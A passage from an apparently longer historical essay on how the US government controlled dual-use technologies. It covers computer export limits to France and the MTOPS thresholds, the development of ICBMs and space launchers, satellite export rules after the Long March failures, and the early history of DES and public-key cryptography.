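SAGE's commercial results lasted longer. MIT licensed magnetic-core memory to IBM and most of its rivals, and earned $25 million in royalties on non-government sales. IBM applied what it had learned from SAGE to SABRE, its airline reservation system. The non-profit company that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and about 6,000 of them had left for other employers. Unlike with radar, the US government funded computer technology before restricting it, and much of the technology soon went on sale.

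### Denying large computers to France

The weapons laboratories' demand for computers made exports sensitive. IBM sold half of its early Stretch supercomputers for nuclear weapons research and design, so a foreign laboratory that bought a similar machine might use it for the same purpose. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, and President Charles de Gaulle wanted a nuclear force under French command.

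The United States opposed new national nuclear forces outside NATO's control, even those of an ally. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (April 1964) directed officials not to help France develop nuclear warheads or strategic delivery systems. The ban also covered sales by private companies if the sales were likely to significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of the French effort, or to identify the United States as a major supplier. The memorandum did not mention computers, so officials had to judge whether a particular machine would make a significant difference to the French effort.

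That autumn, the US government had to decide on two computer sales and a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235, which can be used in bombs. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk urged quick approval of the uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission thought the amount would matter little to the French programme, and a refusal would look like breaking a 1959 agreement. No such agreement covered the computers, and Rusk asked for more time to consider them.

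Washington then refused France advanced computers for weapons design. In an exchange of letters with Michel Debré, the French finance minister, Treasury Secretary Henry Fowler cited American policy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, whose parties promised not to help anyone carry out nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water. A decade later, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, two of Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's advisers, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, saw little basis for the treaty argument.

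De Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry, in 1966. Historians often link it to the American refusal, but French officials were also worried because General Electric, an American company, had taken control of Bull, France's leading computer maker, in 1964. The programme still had close links with the bomb, since its first head, Robert Galley, had come from the French Atomic Energy Commission. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, finds that the government had wanted to create an ordinary industrial business but ended up as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer, much as if it were running a state arsenal. In 1975 the government decided to merge the company it had sponsored with American-controlled Honeywell-Bull.

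It is harder to say how much the refusal slowed French weapons development. France did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1968, but *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) shows that the French authorities did not support thermonuclear research until 1966. Billaud had taken part in the work. Official neglect may therefore explain more of the delay than a shortage of computers.

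The American ban became awkward once relations with France improved. In 1974 Kissinger told the French that Washington would view a request for a CDC 7600, a Control Data supercomputer, favourably, and they ordered one for weapons design. When Control Data applied for an export licence in July 1975, officials in three agencies balked because their only written guidance was the 1964 memorandum and Fowler's letters. IBM also objected, because the government had advised it not to pursue a similar sale.

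In May 1976, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended an exception that would leave the general policy in place. Kissinger argued that the French programme was now so advanced that a denial might slow it but would not stop it. He added that the French might try combining several less powerful American computers they already owned. Twenty years later, the possibility of combining less powerful computers would undermine export controls on computers generally.

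### Putting a number on speed

The United States and its allies also restricted computer sales to communist countries through CoCom, a committee that coordinated their export controls from 1949 to 1994. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that restricting sales was fairly simple while the world had only a few supercomputers, nearly all of them American. Japan then became the other main producer, and in 1984 it and the United States agreed to coordinate sales to third parties.

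By the 1990s, US rules scored computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The exporter worked out how many operations a processor could complete each second at its peak, then adjusted for word length, the number of binary digits it handled at once:

score = peak rate × (1/3 + word length/96)

A processor that completed 600 million operations a second on 64-bit words scored 600 MTOPS, while the same rate on 32-bit words scored 400. For a machine with several processors, the exporter combined their scores, usually giving those after the first less than full weight. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, cautioned that a higher score meant greater theoretical speed but not necessarily better performance on a given task.

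From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Close allies needed no licence, while countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea could expect a refusal. Russia, China, India and Pakistan were in a third tier of countries that might divert computers to weapons work. The government at first set this tier's limit at 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian buyers. It dropped the distinction in 2000. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in these countries. The first two figures predate the tiers and applied more generally.

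| Date of change or announcement | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Between January 1996 and January 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, equivalent to doubling every 15 months. The government did not change it for the first three and a half years, then raised it five times over the next two and a half years.

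### How quickly a fixed limit expires

If a limit is L, a current machine scores p, and performance doubles every T months, then machines of that kind will reach the limit after

T × log₂(L/p) months.

In 2004 the faster new desktop computers scored about 12,000 MTOPS. The limit of 190,000 was about 16 times higher, or four doublings, so desktops would reach it in six years if performance doubled every 18 months, or in eight years if it doubled every 24 months. The same arithmetic applies to any fixed threshold in a growing field, including the 10²⁶ operations that the US government later used for AI, although that figure measures the total computation used to train a model rather than a machine's speed.

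The limit left no such margin for servers. The government reportedly chose 190,000 because a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors scored exactly that. At the same rates of progress, a server twice as fast, which would need a licence, would be on sale within two years. By the formula, the previous increase, from 28,000 to 85,000, should have lasted between 2.4 and 3.2 years, but the government raised the limit again after one year. Manufacturers could build faster machines by adding processors as well as by waiting for better chips, and they lobbied for higher limits.

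Congress made the limit harder to change. In 1997 US officials discovered that a Chinese military research institute in Changsha had a Sun Microsystems computer, which a distributor had sold without an export licence. Russia had also evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that designed its hydrogen bomb. That November, Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier, and required the government to check on such machines after delivery. The president could raise the figure, but only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, it rises by about 26 percent in six months. Congress later shortened the waiting period to 60 days.

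Inspections also fell behind, and in January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress that about 700 were outstanding, some for computers no longer fast enough to need controls. President Bill Clinton had said a year earlier that he favoured ending these export controls, but the 1997 law prevented it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements.

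### Clusters and the new formula

The larger difficulty was that buyers could link computers together to get more power. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this, so a limit on each machine did not limit the total power a laboratory could assemble. Kissinger's point about the French now applied to anyone who could buy enough ordinary computers and the equipment to connect them.

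*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) had already concluded that the United States could not effectively control some computer exports. The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the study, which helped shape the 1996 limits. A follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set out three conditions for controls to work: some important military problems must need very fast computers, hostile or worrying countries must be capable of pursuing those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. A useful limit must therefore lie above the performance of machines that anyone can buy and below the performance that the military problems require. This range narrows as ordinary machines improve.

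In practice officials paid more attention to the lower end. GAO found that the Clinton administration had based its increases on which computers were widely available, without clearly identifying the military uses it wanted to prevent. Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, all called for an end to MTOPS, but they disagreed about what should follow. The board preferred to rely on controls on software, while the think tank argued that no measure of hardware would work.

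The government kept a hardware limit but changed how it measured speed. In April 2006 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the new rule, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau objected mainly that the old measure, MTOPS, ranked the wrong machines too highly. Cheap processors had gained extra circuits for sound and video, which work on short data words, and counting these circuits could double a machine's apparent scientific power. MTOPS also underrated vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole series of numbers and are especially useful for some military simulations.

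The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on the long floating-point numbers that scientific calculations need. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), based on trillions of these operations per second. The bureau multiplied the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, to reflect how much of their theoretical speed they deliver in real use. It set the limit at 0.75 WT, so vector computers needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops and other computers needed one above 2.5 teraflops.

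The new limit freed many common systems but still covered the specialised machines that American weapons laboratories bought. The bureau acknowledged that the limit took account of Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers. This limit would also become outdated, as the bureau expected a processor rated at 0.0384 WT to be in production by the end of 2007, and twenty of those would exceed it. In June 2006 GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the White House had not fully provided the security analysis that Congress required.

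The bureau kept some old limits after the change. For certain countries under anti-terrorism controls, the threshold had stayed at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of the Intel 386, a desktop processor from 1985. The bureau converted this limit to 0.00001 WT.

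## Space launch, 1946 to the present

Long-range missiles made the SAGE air-defence system obsolete, and the same rockets put the first satellites into orbit. The United States twice decided to treat this technology as vital. Between 1953 and 1955, a small group of scientists and officials working in secret secured the highest priority in American weapons research for the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In October 1957 a Soviet satellite alarmed Congress and the press, and within a year the United States had a civilian space agency, a new military research agency and federal money for science education.

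### Why one rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts through space, like a thrown stone, until it falls on its target. A satellite launcher does the same but reaches a higher speed. At about 7.9 kilometres a second, the Earth's surface curves away as fast as the satellite falls, so it never lands. If one ignores the atmosphere and the Earth's rotation, the lowest speed v that will carry a missile a distance d is given by

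v² = v₀² × 2s/(1 + s), where s = sin(d/2R),

with v₀ the orbital speed, R the Earth's radius and the angle in radians. For 8,000 kilometres, roughly the distance between the United States and Russia, v comes to 6.8 kilometres a second, or 86 percent of orbital speed.

A long-range missile can make up the speed it lacks for orbit by carrying a lighter load. If exhaust leaves the engine at 3 kilometres a second, gaining the last 1.1 kilometres a second of speed cuts the mass that a rocket can deliver by about 30 percent. The tanks and engines weigh the same, so the whole reduction has to come from the payload. A missile built for a heavy warhead can therefore orbit a lighter satellite, and a country that orbits a heavy satellite could send an even heavier warhead across an ocean.

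A satellite launch does not show that a warhead would survive its fall through the atmosphere or land near its target. Engineers had expected slender nose cones to cut through the air, but the cones melted in tests. In 1952 H. Julian Allen, at a government aeronautics laboratory in California, realised that a blunt nose would create a shock wave that carried much of the heat away. Gainor (2011), in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, argues that historians have given Allen too little credit for making the ICBM possible.

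### Lighter warheads and the Teapot Committee

The first American satellite proposals attracted little support. In early 1946 General Curtis LeMay, who ran research for the Army Air Forces, learned that the Navy was studying satellites and gave Project RAND, a new advisory group at Douglas Aircraft, three weeks to produce its own study. RAND's engineers ruled out satellites as weapon carriers but thought they could observe the weather, relay messages and photograph enemy territory. According to RAND's page on the study, *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), one of the contributors, James Lipp, imagined nine months later the "consternation and admiration" Americans would feel if another country launched a satellite first. In March 1948 a Pentagon panel of civilian scientists agreed that a satellite was feasible but found no use that justified the cost, and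 recommended delaying construction.

Long-range missiles fared little better, for a similar reason. Early atomic bombs were heavy and, by later standards, weak, so a missile carrying one would have had to be enormous and extremely accurate. Bernard Schriever, the Air Force general who later ran the programme, estimated that an ICBM designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. The Atlas missile that the Air Force eventually flew weighed about a quarter as much and had three engines.

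The first hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested on 1 November 1952, weighed 82 tons. But in March 1953 two of the scientists involved, Edward Teller and John von Neumann, told an Air Force advisory board that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could explode with the force of a million tons of TNT. That would be fifty times as powerful as the warhead then planned for Atlas. Schriever, who was in the audience, went to Princeton in May to check the forecast with von Neumann. Twelve days later Trevor Gardner, the Air Force secretary's special assistant for research, made the same trip.

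Gardner became the missile's sponsor. The Air Staff wanted its own scientific board to review the programme, but Gardner obtained an independent committee under von Neumann, code-named Tea Pot, and chose members he hoped could influence sceptical officers. The committee reported on 10 February 1954. It thought the warhead might weigh only 1,500 pounds, half the earlier figure, and that the missile need only land within two or three nautical miles of its target, instead of within 1,500 feet.

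The greater power of the bomb explains only part of that second change. The radius of a given level of blast damage grows with the cube root of a bomb's power, so a fiftyfold increase in power multiplies the radius by about 3.7. That would increase 1,500 feet to roughly 5,500 feet, less than half of two nautical miles, which is about 12,000 feet. The committee apparently also abandoned a requirement that had been stricter than necessary. Bruno Augenstein, a RAND physicist who had briefed the committee on his own study in December 1953, likewise criticised the "very severe performance specifications" and thought a lighter warhead would allow a missile 40 percent smaller.

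Von Neumann's committee justified the programme mainly by the danger that the Soviet Union was ahead, although it toned down a more alarming draft and acknowledged that the intelligence was too thin for a firm estimate. Von Neumann then added a personal statement of "grave concern". In securitization terms, an expert presented a threat to national survival to an enabling audience of a few senior officials. In March 1954 the Air Force's commanders endorsed Gardner's plan, partly because they feared losing the missile to the Army, and on 19 March the secretary of the Air Force ordered them to proceed. That summer, Schriever and a small staff in civilian clothes moved into an abandoned school near Los Angeles. According to the National Park Service's *The American ICBM Program*, even the initials of their office were secret.

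Historians disagree about why this took so long. The political scientist Edmund Beard blamed the Air Force's attachment to its bombers, and Bair, in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, also points to competition between missiles and bombers for missions and money. Gainor replies that weak warheads and unsolved engineering problems mattered more, and that well-informed people outside the Air Force also put bombers and air defence first. His account better explains why the decision came in 1954 rather than 1948. But the Air Staff had resisted speeding up Atlas in 1951 and 1952, and the new warheads did not remove that resistance by themselves, so Gardner had to bypass it.

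### The Killian report, NSC 5520 and top priority

President Dwight Eisenhower was preoccupied with the risk of a nuclear Pearl Harbor. In March 1954 he asked a group of scientists to study how to prevent a surprise attack. The panel, led by MIT president James Killian, reported on 14 February 1955. It recommended giving the ICBM the highest national priority, building intermediate-range missiles, and launching a small scientific satellite. Hall, in *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, explains that the satellite had a legal purpose. An aircraft that crossed the Soviet Union without permission would violate Soviet airspace, but nobody had settled whether the same rule applied in orbit. If a scientific satellite passed over every country without objection, it could set a precedent for reconnaissance satellites.

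Eisenhower approved this plan in May 1955. The National Security Council's *NSC 5520* (1955) estimated the cost at about $20 million and advised launching under international auspices to emphasise peaceful aims. It also advised against any step that implied a need for other countries' consent. It did not regard a satellite as a weapon, because a bomb released from one would continue alongside it in orbit. But it warned that the first country to launch would gain prestige, and that people would see the connection with long-range missiles. Nelson Rockefeller, a presidential adviser, called the satellite effort a race that the United States could not afford to lose.

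The ICBM nominally had the Pentagon's highest priority, but so did about 180 other projects, Bowie (1955) told the acting secretary of state in *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff*. By some estimates, he wrote, cutting through routine approvals could save a year or more. On 8 September 1955 the National Security Council (1955) debated whether to pursue the missile with all "practicable" speed or all "possible" speed. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey preferred "practicable" because it implied some control over spending. Herbert Hoover Jr., speaking for the State Department, wanted to try every approach even if this wasted money, as in the wartime atomic bomb project. He feared that allies would turn neutral if the Soviet Union had an ICBM first. Von Neumann observed that the council knew what it meant, but that the exact words would matter more to people further down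 the chain of command.

Eisenhower rejected a crash programme, but the order he approved on 13 September 1955 gave the ICBM "highest priority above all others" and called for "maximum urgency". The order's text is in the National Security Council's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960). By that September, two years before Sputnik, the government had settled the missile's funding, secrecy and priority without public debate.

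The satellite received no such priority. Officials gave the job to the Navy's Vanguard, a new rocket based on research models, to keep the satellite visibly separate from weapons. In September 1956 an Army rocket climbed to 682 miles, high enough to launch a satellite, but Army officials had warned its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put one in the nose. Two months later the secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, forbade his service to build even a mock-up of its reconnaissance satellite without his permission. In July 1957 Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told Quarles that the Soviet Union could probably launch a satellite that year. Officials had also had Lipp's warning a decade earlier, but they did not change their plans.

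### Sputnik and the public decision

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a 184-pound sphere with a radio transmitter, on 4 October 1957. The launch used the R-7, a rocket that the Soviets had tested as an intercontinental ballistic missile that summer. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the *New York Times* that only the technically ignorant could now doubt that his country had such a missile. The launch was good evidence of the rocket's thrust, but not that a Soviet warhead would land near its target.

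In *The President's News Conference* of 9 October, Eisenhower (1957) said that Sputnik did not raise his concern about security by "one iota", though it proved that Soviet rockets were very powerful. He also told reporters that the American satellite's whole purpose was scientific and that even the scientists had not considered it a security instrument. This was misleading, because the policy he had approved in 1955 listed military benefits and the test of "freedom of space". Quarles had told him privately the day before that the Russians might have helped the United States by establishing the right of satellites to fly over other countries. This was Eisenhower's best reason for calm, but he could not give it to the public without revealing his plans for spying from orbit.

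Democrats in Congress had no reason to be as patient as Eisenhower. Senator Stuart Symington blamed Republican spending cuts for "growing Communist superiority" in missiles. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings on 25 November, three weeks after the Soviet Union launched its second satellite, which weighed more than half a ton and carried a dog. His subcommittee heard 73 expert witnesses over six weeks, according to NASA's *60 years ago*. In January Johnson told Democratic senators that whoever won the race for space would gain "total control over the earth".

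*Sputnik and the Race for Space* recounts the historian Yanek Mieczkowski's argument that politicians, journalists and interested scientists generated most of the alarm over Sputnik, contrary to the common account of mass panic. The timing partly supports him, since the furore took several days to build while commentators worked out what the launch meant. But the government responded to the alarm in Congress and the press, whatever most Americans felt.

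Sputnik affected the American space programme much more than the missile programme. The ICBM already had top priority, and in January 1958 Eisenhower gave satellites the same priority. He also created ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and temporarily put it in charge of all American space projects. Congress passed his proposal for a civilian agency, and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October 1958. The Pentagon kept military space work. The National Defense Education Act of the same year funded student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

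The critics' most influential claim, that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in missiles, was wrong. John Kennedy used this "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. Hall writes that Eisenhower knew it was false but would not reveal the secret reconnaissance that disproved it. "Knew" may be too strong, because official intelligence estimates still predicted a sizeable Soviet force. In September 1961, after a year of American satellite photographs, analysts reduced their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

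Soviet rockets were larger because Soviet bombs were heavier. In the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* (1960), a CIA official explains that Soviet engineers had settled on the design of their ICBM before they had a light hydrogen bomb. The Americans waited a little longer, so they could build a missile about half the size. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates called this the correct military decision, although it left the country without a large rocket for space. The American lead in warheads thus contributed to the country's embarrassment over satellites, but the public drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

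### Europe and the road to Ariane

Atlas, Titan and Thor became satellite launchers, and for more than a decade Western countries that wanted to reach orbit depended largely on the United States. NASA readily launched foreign scientific satellites. Foreign governments found it harder to get American help with building a rocket or with launching a satellite that might compete with American business.

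Two American policies limited the help that European launcher programmes could get. The 1964 memorandum that kept large computers from the French bomb programme also barred help with strategic missiles, which shared much of their guidance and engine technology with space launchers. A directive of September 1965 required officials to withhold assistance that would encourage communications satellites outside Intelsat, the international system that the United States had helped to create a year earlier and that an American company managed. The Johnson administration still decided in July 1966 to offer help to the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), partly in the hope that a joint civilian rocket would draw French engineers away from national missiles.

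ELDO's rocket, Europa, had a British first stage derived from a cancelled missile, a French second stage and a German third. It never orbited a satellite. After its last launch failed in November 1971, France and West Germany had no way to launch Symphonie, a pair of experimental communications satellites they were building together. They turned to NASA, and the United States agreed to launch the satellites on condition that the two governments used them only for experiments and not for a commercial service. American Delta rockets, descended from the Thor missile, carried the first in December 1974 and the second in August 1975.

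France had wanted an independent launcher since the 1960s, and European ministers approved the rocket that became Ariane in July 1973, before the final Symphonie agreement was signed. Symphonie therefore only partly explains the decision, though French officials later cited it as the reason Europe needed its own launcher. In the negotiations of the early 1970s, American officials had made clear their reservations about commercial satellites, which were meant to protect one commercial system and slow the spread of missile technology. This strengthened the French case with partners who thought it cheaper to buy American launches, and France agreed to pay more than 60 percent of the cost. Ariane first flew in December 1979, and Arianespace, the company that sold it, became the main competitor to the United States in launch, later winning about half of the world's commercial launches.

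### *Challenger* and assured access

The United States then made itself dependent on a single launcher. To spread the cost of the space shuttle over as many flights as possible, the government planned to launch nearly all its satellites on it and let production of older rockets wind down. Pete Aldridge, a senior Air Force official, argued that military satellites needed a backup. NASA opposed him because launching satellites on other rockets would raise the shuttle's cost per flight. Aldridge won a limited exception in February 1985, when President Ronald Reagan allowed the Air Force to buy ten large expendable rockets.

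On 28 January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. After an Air Force Titan exploded in April and a Delta failed in May, the United States could launch almost no large satellites for a time. Reagan announced in August that the shuttle would stop carrying commercial satellites. The Air Force bought more Titans and ordered new versions of Delta and Atlas, whose makers could also sell launches to private customers. This policy became known as assured access to space, and Congress later wrote into law that the government should sustain at least two families of launch vehicles for national security.

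The episode fits Kingdon's account closely. Aldridge had a proposal, a contract and a set of arguments ready before the accident, and the accident removed the opposition. The remedy was unusual among security measures because it gave private firms a larger role. The Pentagon considered it dangerous to depend on one supplier, even though that supplier was another part of the US government.

### Chinese rockets and the 1999 law

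With the shuttle grounded and Ariane heavily booked, satellite owners looked to China, which offered cheap launches on its Long March rockets. In September 1988 Reagan agreed to let American-built satellites fly on them. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned such launches unless the president found them in the national interest, and successive presidents repeatedly did. American guards were supposed to keep Chinese engineers away from each satellite's technology. Meanwhile the government moved commercial communications satellites in stages from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list, finishing in 1996.

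On 15 February 1996, China's new Long March 3B rocket tipped over just after lift-off and crashed into a hillside about 22 seconds later. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. Chinese officials reported six deaths, though some foreign witnesses suspected many more. The officials blamed the crash on a broken wire in the guidance unit. Insurers wanted an independent opinion before they would cover further launches, so Loral organised a review committee that included engineers from its rival Hughes. The committee doubted that the Chinese explanation accounted for all the flight data and suggested other faults to examine. Loral sent the committee's findings to China without an export licence. Chinese engineers eventually traced the failure to a different part of the guidance unit.

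The reviewers provided only advice, not controlled hardware. But the Long March family descends from a Chinese ICBM, and experience diagnosing a faulty guidance system is useful to anyone who builds missiles. Federal investigators also examined advice Hughes had given after an earlier Long March failure, in January 1995. Hughes had obtained Commerce Department approval, but State Department officials later said that Commerce had no authority to give it.

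The *New York Times* reported on the investigation in April 1998, and the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. In the public version of its report, released in May 1999, the committee concluded that both companies had given China information that improved the reliability of its rockets and could help its missiles. In December 1999, scholars at Stanford University replied that the committee had overstated much of its case. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million to settle the government's charges, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed in 2003 to pay $32 million.

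In October 1998, before the committee had finished, Congress ordered all satellites and their components back onto the munitions list, effective March 1999. Officials normally decide what belongs on that list, but Congress wrote this change into law, so no president could reverse it alone. The law applied to sales to all countries, including NATO allies. An American firm could need State Department approval to discuss technical details with a French customer or a British insurer. The owner of a foreign satellite that contained even one listed American part needed American permission to send it to another country for launch.

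### How much did the law cost American firms?

American satellite makers lost a good deal of market share over the next decade, though estimates vary depending on what is counted. Industry groups often cited a fall in the US share of the world satellite market from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. Another common estimate is a fall from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent in 2008. Customers ordered only about twenty large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could shift the percentages noticeably.

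Competitors' response is the clearest evidence that the 1999 law mattered. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, designed a satellite that it advertised as free of parts covered by the American munitions rules, and China launched several from 2005. Buyers would have had little reason to want such a satellite without the law.

Other causes also contributed to the loss of market share. The telecommunications boom collapsed, and the satellite telephone company Iridium went bankrupt in August 1999, five months after the law took effect. European firms merged into larger competitors with public support, and a weak euro made their products cheaper. Comparing market shares before and after 1999 mixes these effects with those of export controls. The controls plausibly account for some of the loss, particularly among makers of small components, for whom licensing was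 a heavy fixed cost, but nobody has convincingly measured how much. The controls also did not prevent China from building reliable rockets. After another failure in August 1996, the Long March family flew for more than a decade without losing a satellite to a complete launch failure.

In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could safely return to the dual-use list. A law of January 2013 gave the president back the power to move them, and new rules took effect during 2014. These changes undid part of a measure that Congress had passed about fifteen years earlier, within six months of a newspaper story. Many satellites with military or advanced imaging capabilities stayed on the munitions list. The ban on sending American satellites or their parts to China for launch also remained in force, and it still applies to satellites on the dual-use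 list.

### Dependence on private launch firms

The American launch industry recovered after making no commercial launches in 2011. SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded in 2002, undercut its competitors with the Falcon 9, whose first stage lands and flies again. NASA had helped pay for the rocket's development through contracts to carry cargo to the International Space Station. In 2024 SpaceX made 134 of the world's roughly 260 orbital launch attempts, most of them for its own Starlink communications satellites.

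The Pentagon's main launch supplier, United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, used Russian engines on its Atlas V rocket. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, a Russian deputy prime minister threatened to stop selling the engines for military launches. Congress restricted further purchases, and the Air Force certified SpaceX as a second supplier in 2015.

In April 2025 the US Space Force divided contracts worth about $13.7 billion for its most demanding launches among three companies. SpaceX was to receive 28 missions, United Launch Alliance 19 and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin seven. This satisfied the legal preference for more than one supplier, but SpaceX's two competitors were less ready. United Launch Alliance's new Vulcan rocket had won certification only the month before, and Blue Origin's New Glenn had flown once.

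Two months later a personal quarrel showed how much leverage the largest supplier had. On 5 June 2025 President Donald Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin to retire Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly taking astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts for possible waste and concluded that they could not end most of them because the work was critical to the Pentagon and NASA.

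## Cryptography, 1973 to 2000

Governments brought radar, computers and long-range rockets under security control as they learned what each could do, but the US government already controlled cryptography, the craft of making messages unreadable to outsiders. Until the 1970s, cryptography was largely the domain of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). William Friedman, the Army's leading codebreaker, made nine cryptographic inventions between 1933 and 1944, and the Army considered two of them too sensitive even for a secret patent application. In 1956 Congress voted to pay him $100,000 for inventions that he had not been free to sell.

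During the 1970s, banks, computer companies and university mathematicians began working on cryptography. Good public ciphers helped the NSA protect American communications but made foreign communications harder for it to read. The agency first tried to restrict what these newcomers published, and later what they exported.

### The Data Encryption Standard

A modern cipher can scramble messages by a published method because its security depends on a secret key, a string of binary digits (bits) that the sender and receiver share. An outsider can try every possible key, an attack called brute force, but each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A flaw in the method may allow a faster attack.

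In 1971 Lloyds Bank asked IBM how to protect transactions made at cash-dispensing terminals, and IBM supplied Lucifer, a cipher by its researcher Horst Feistel. The National Bureau of Standards wanted a single cipher for all the government's unclassified data. It advertised for proposals in May 1973, received few, and tried again in August 1974. The NSA had started designing its own cipher when it learned that IBM was improving Lucifer. The agency gave Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM project, a security clearance and worked with him.

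NSA officials disagreed about whether to help. Those in favour thought securing American communications mattered more than reading other people's. A dominant standard might also drive out competing ciphers and leave the agency fewer to break.

The result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), became official in 1977. It passes each 64-bit block of a message through 16 rounds of substitution and rearrangement. The NSA helped IBM with the S-boxes, the tables that control the substitutions, and argued for a shorter key. They settled on 56 bits. IBM's original submission had a 112-bit key, according to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, but according to other accounts, IBM wanted 64 bits and the NSA wanted 48.

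Academic critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes. The bureau held a workshop on the cipher's mathematics in September 1976, which Branstad, Gait and Katzke wrote up. The participants found DES sound, but they could not check all of IBM's design criteria because the NSA had asked the company not to discuss some of what it had learned in testing. The suspicion of a hidden weakness turned out to be wrong. In 1990 two Israeli researchers published differential cryptanalysis, a shortcut that breaks many ciphers by tracking how small changes in a message alter the output. DES resisted it unusually well, and Don Coppersmith of IBM said the designers had known of the method all along.

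The critics of DES had a better case against its short key. In 1976 and 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, of Stanford University, estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in a day. They thought only organisations like the NSA could afford one, but that DES would be totally insecure by 1990. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) reports that most participants at an earlier workshop expected a machine to cost $10 million to $12 million but take between six months and ten years to try every key. The committee found that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. Most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years.

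Nobody publicly broke DES for about twenty years, though an intelligence agency that had done so earlier would have kept it secret. The NSA had helped to protect DES against attacks faster than trying every key, but left the key short enough for a very rich attacker to try them all.

### Public keys

DES left unsolved the older problem of distributing keys. Two people need the same key before they can communicate securely, and they can't safely send it over the line they want to protect. A group of 1,000 people needs 499,500 keys if every pair has its own. Governments could send keys by courier, but companies that had never dealt with each other needed a cheaper method.

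Diffie and Hellman published a solution in November 1976. Van Oorschot, in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, credits their paper with explaining both public-key cryptography and what became known as Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In the exchange, two people openly agree on a large prime number p and a base g. One chooses a secret number a and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p, written gᵃ mod p. The other chooses a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each then raises the number received to his or her own secret power, and both arrive at the same key:

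(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ (mod p)

An eavesdropper can see p, g and both transmitted numbers, but if p is large enough, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover a or b quickly.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised RSA, a system in which each user publishes one key and keeps another. The user multiplies two primes, p and q, to get n, then picks numbers e and d so that ed leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone can encrypt a message m with the public numbers n and e, but only the holder of d can decrypt the result c:

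c = mᵉ mod n, m = cᵈ mod n

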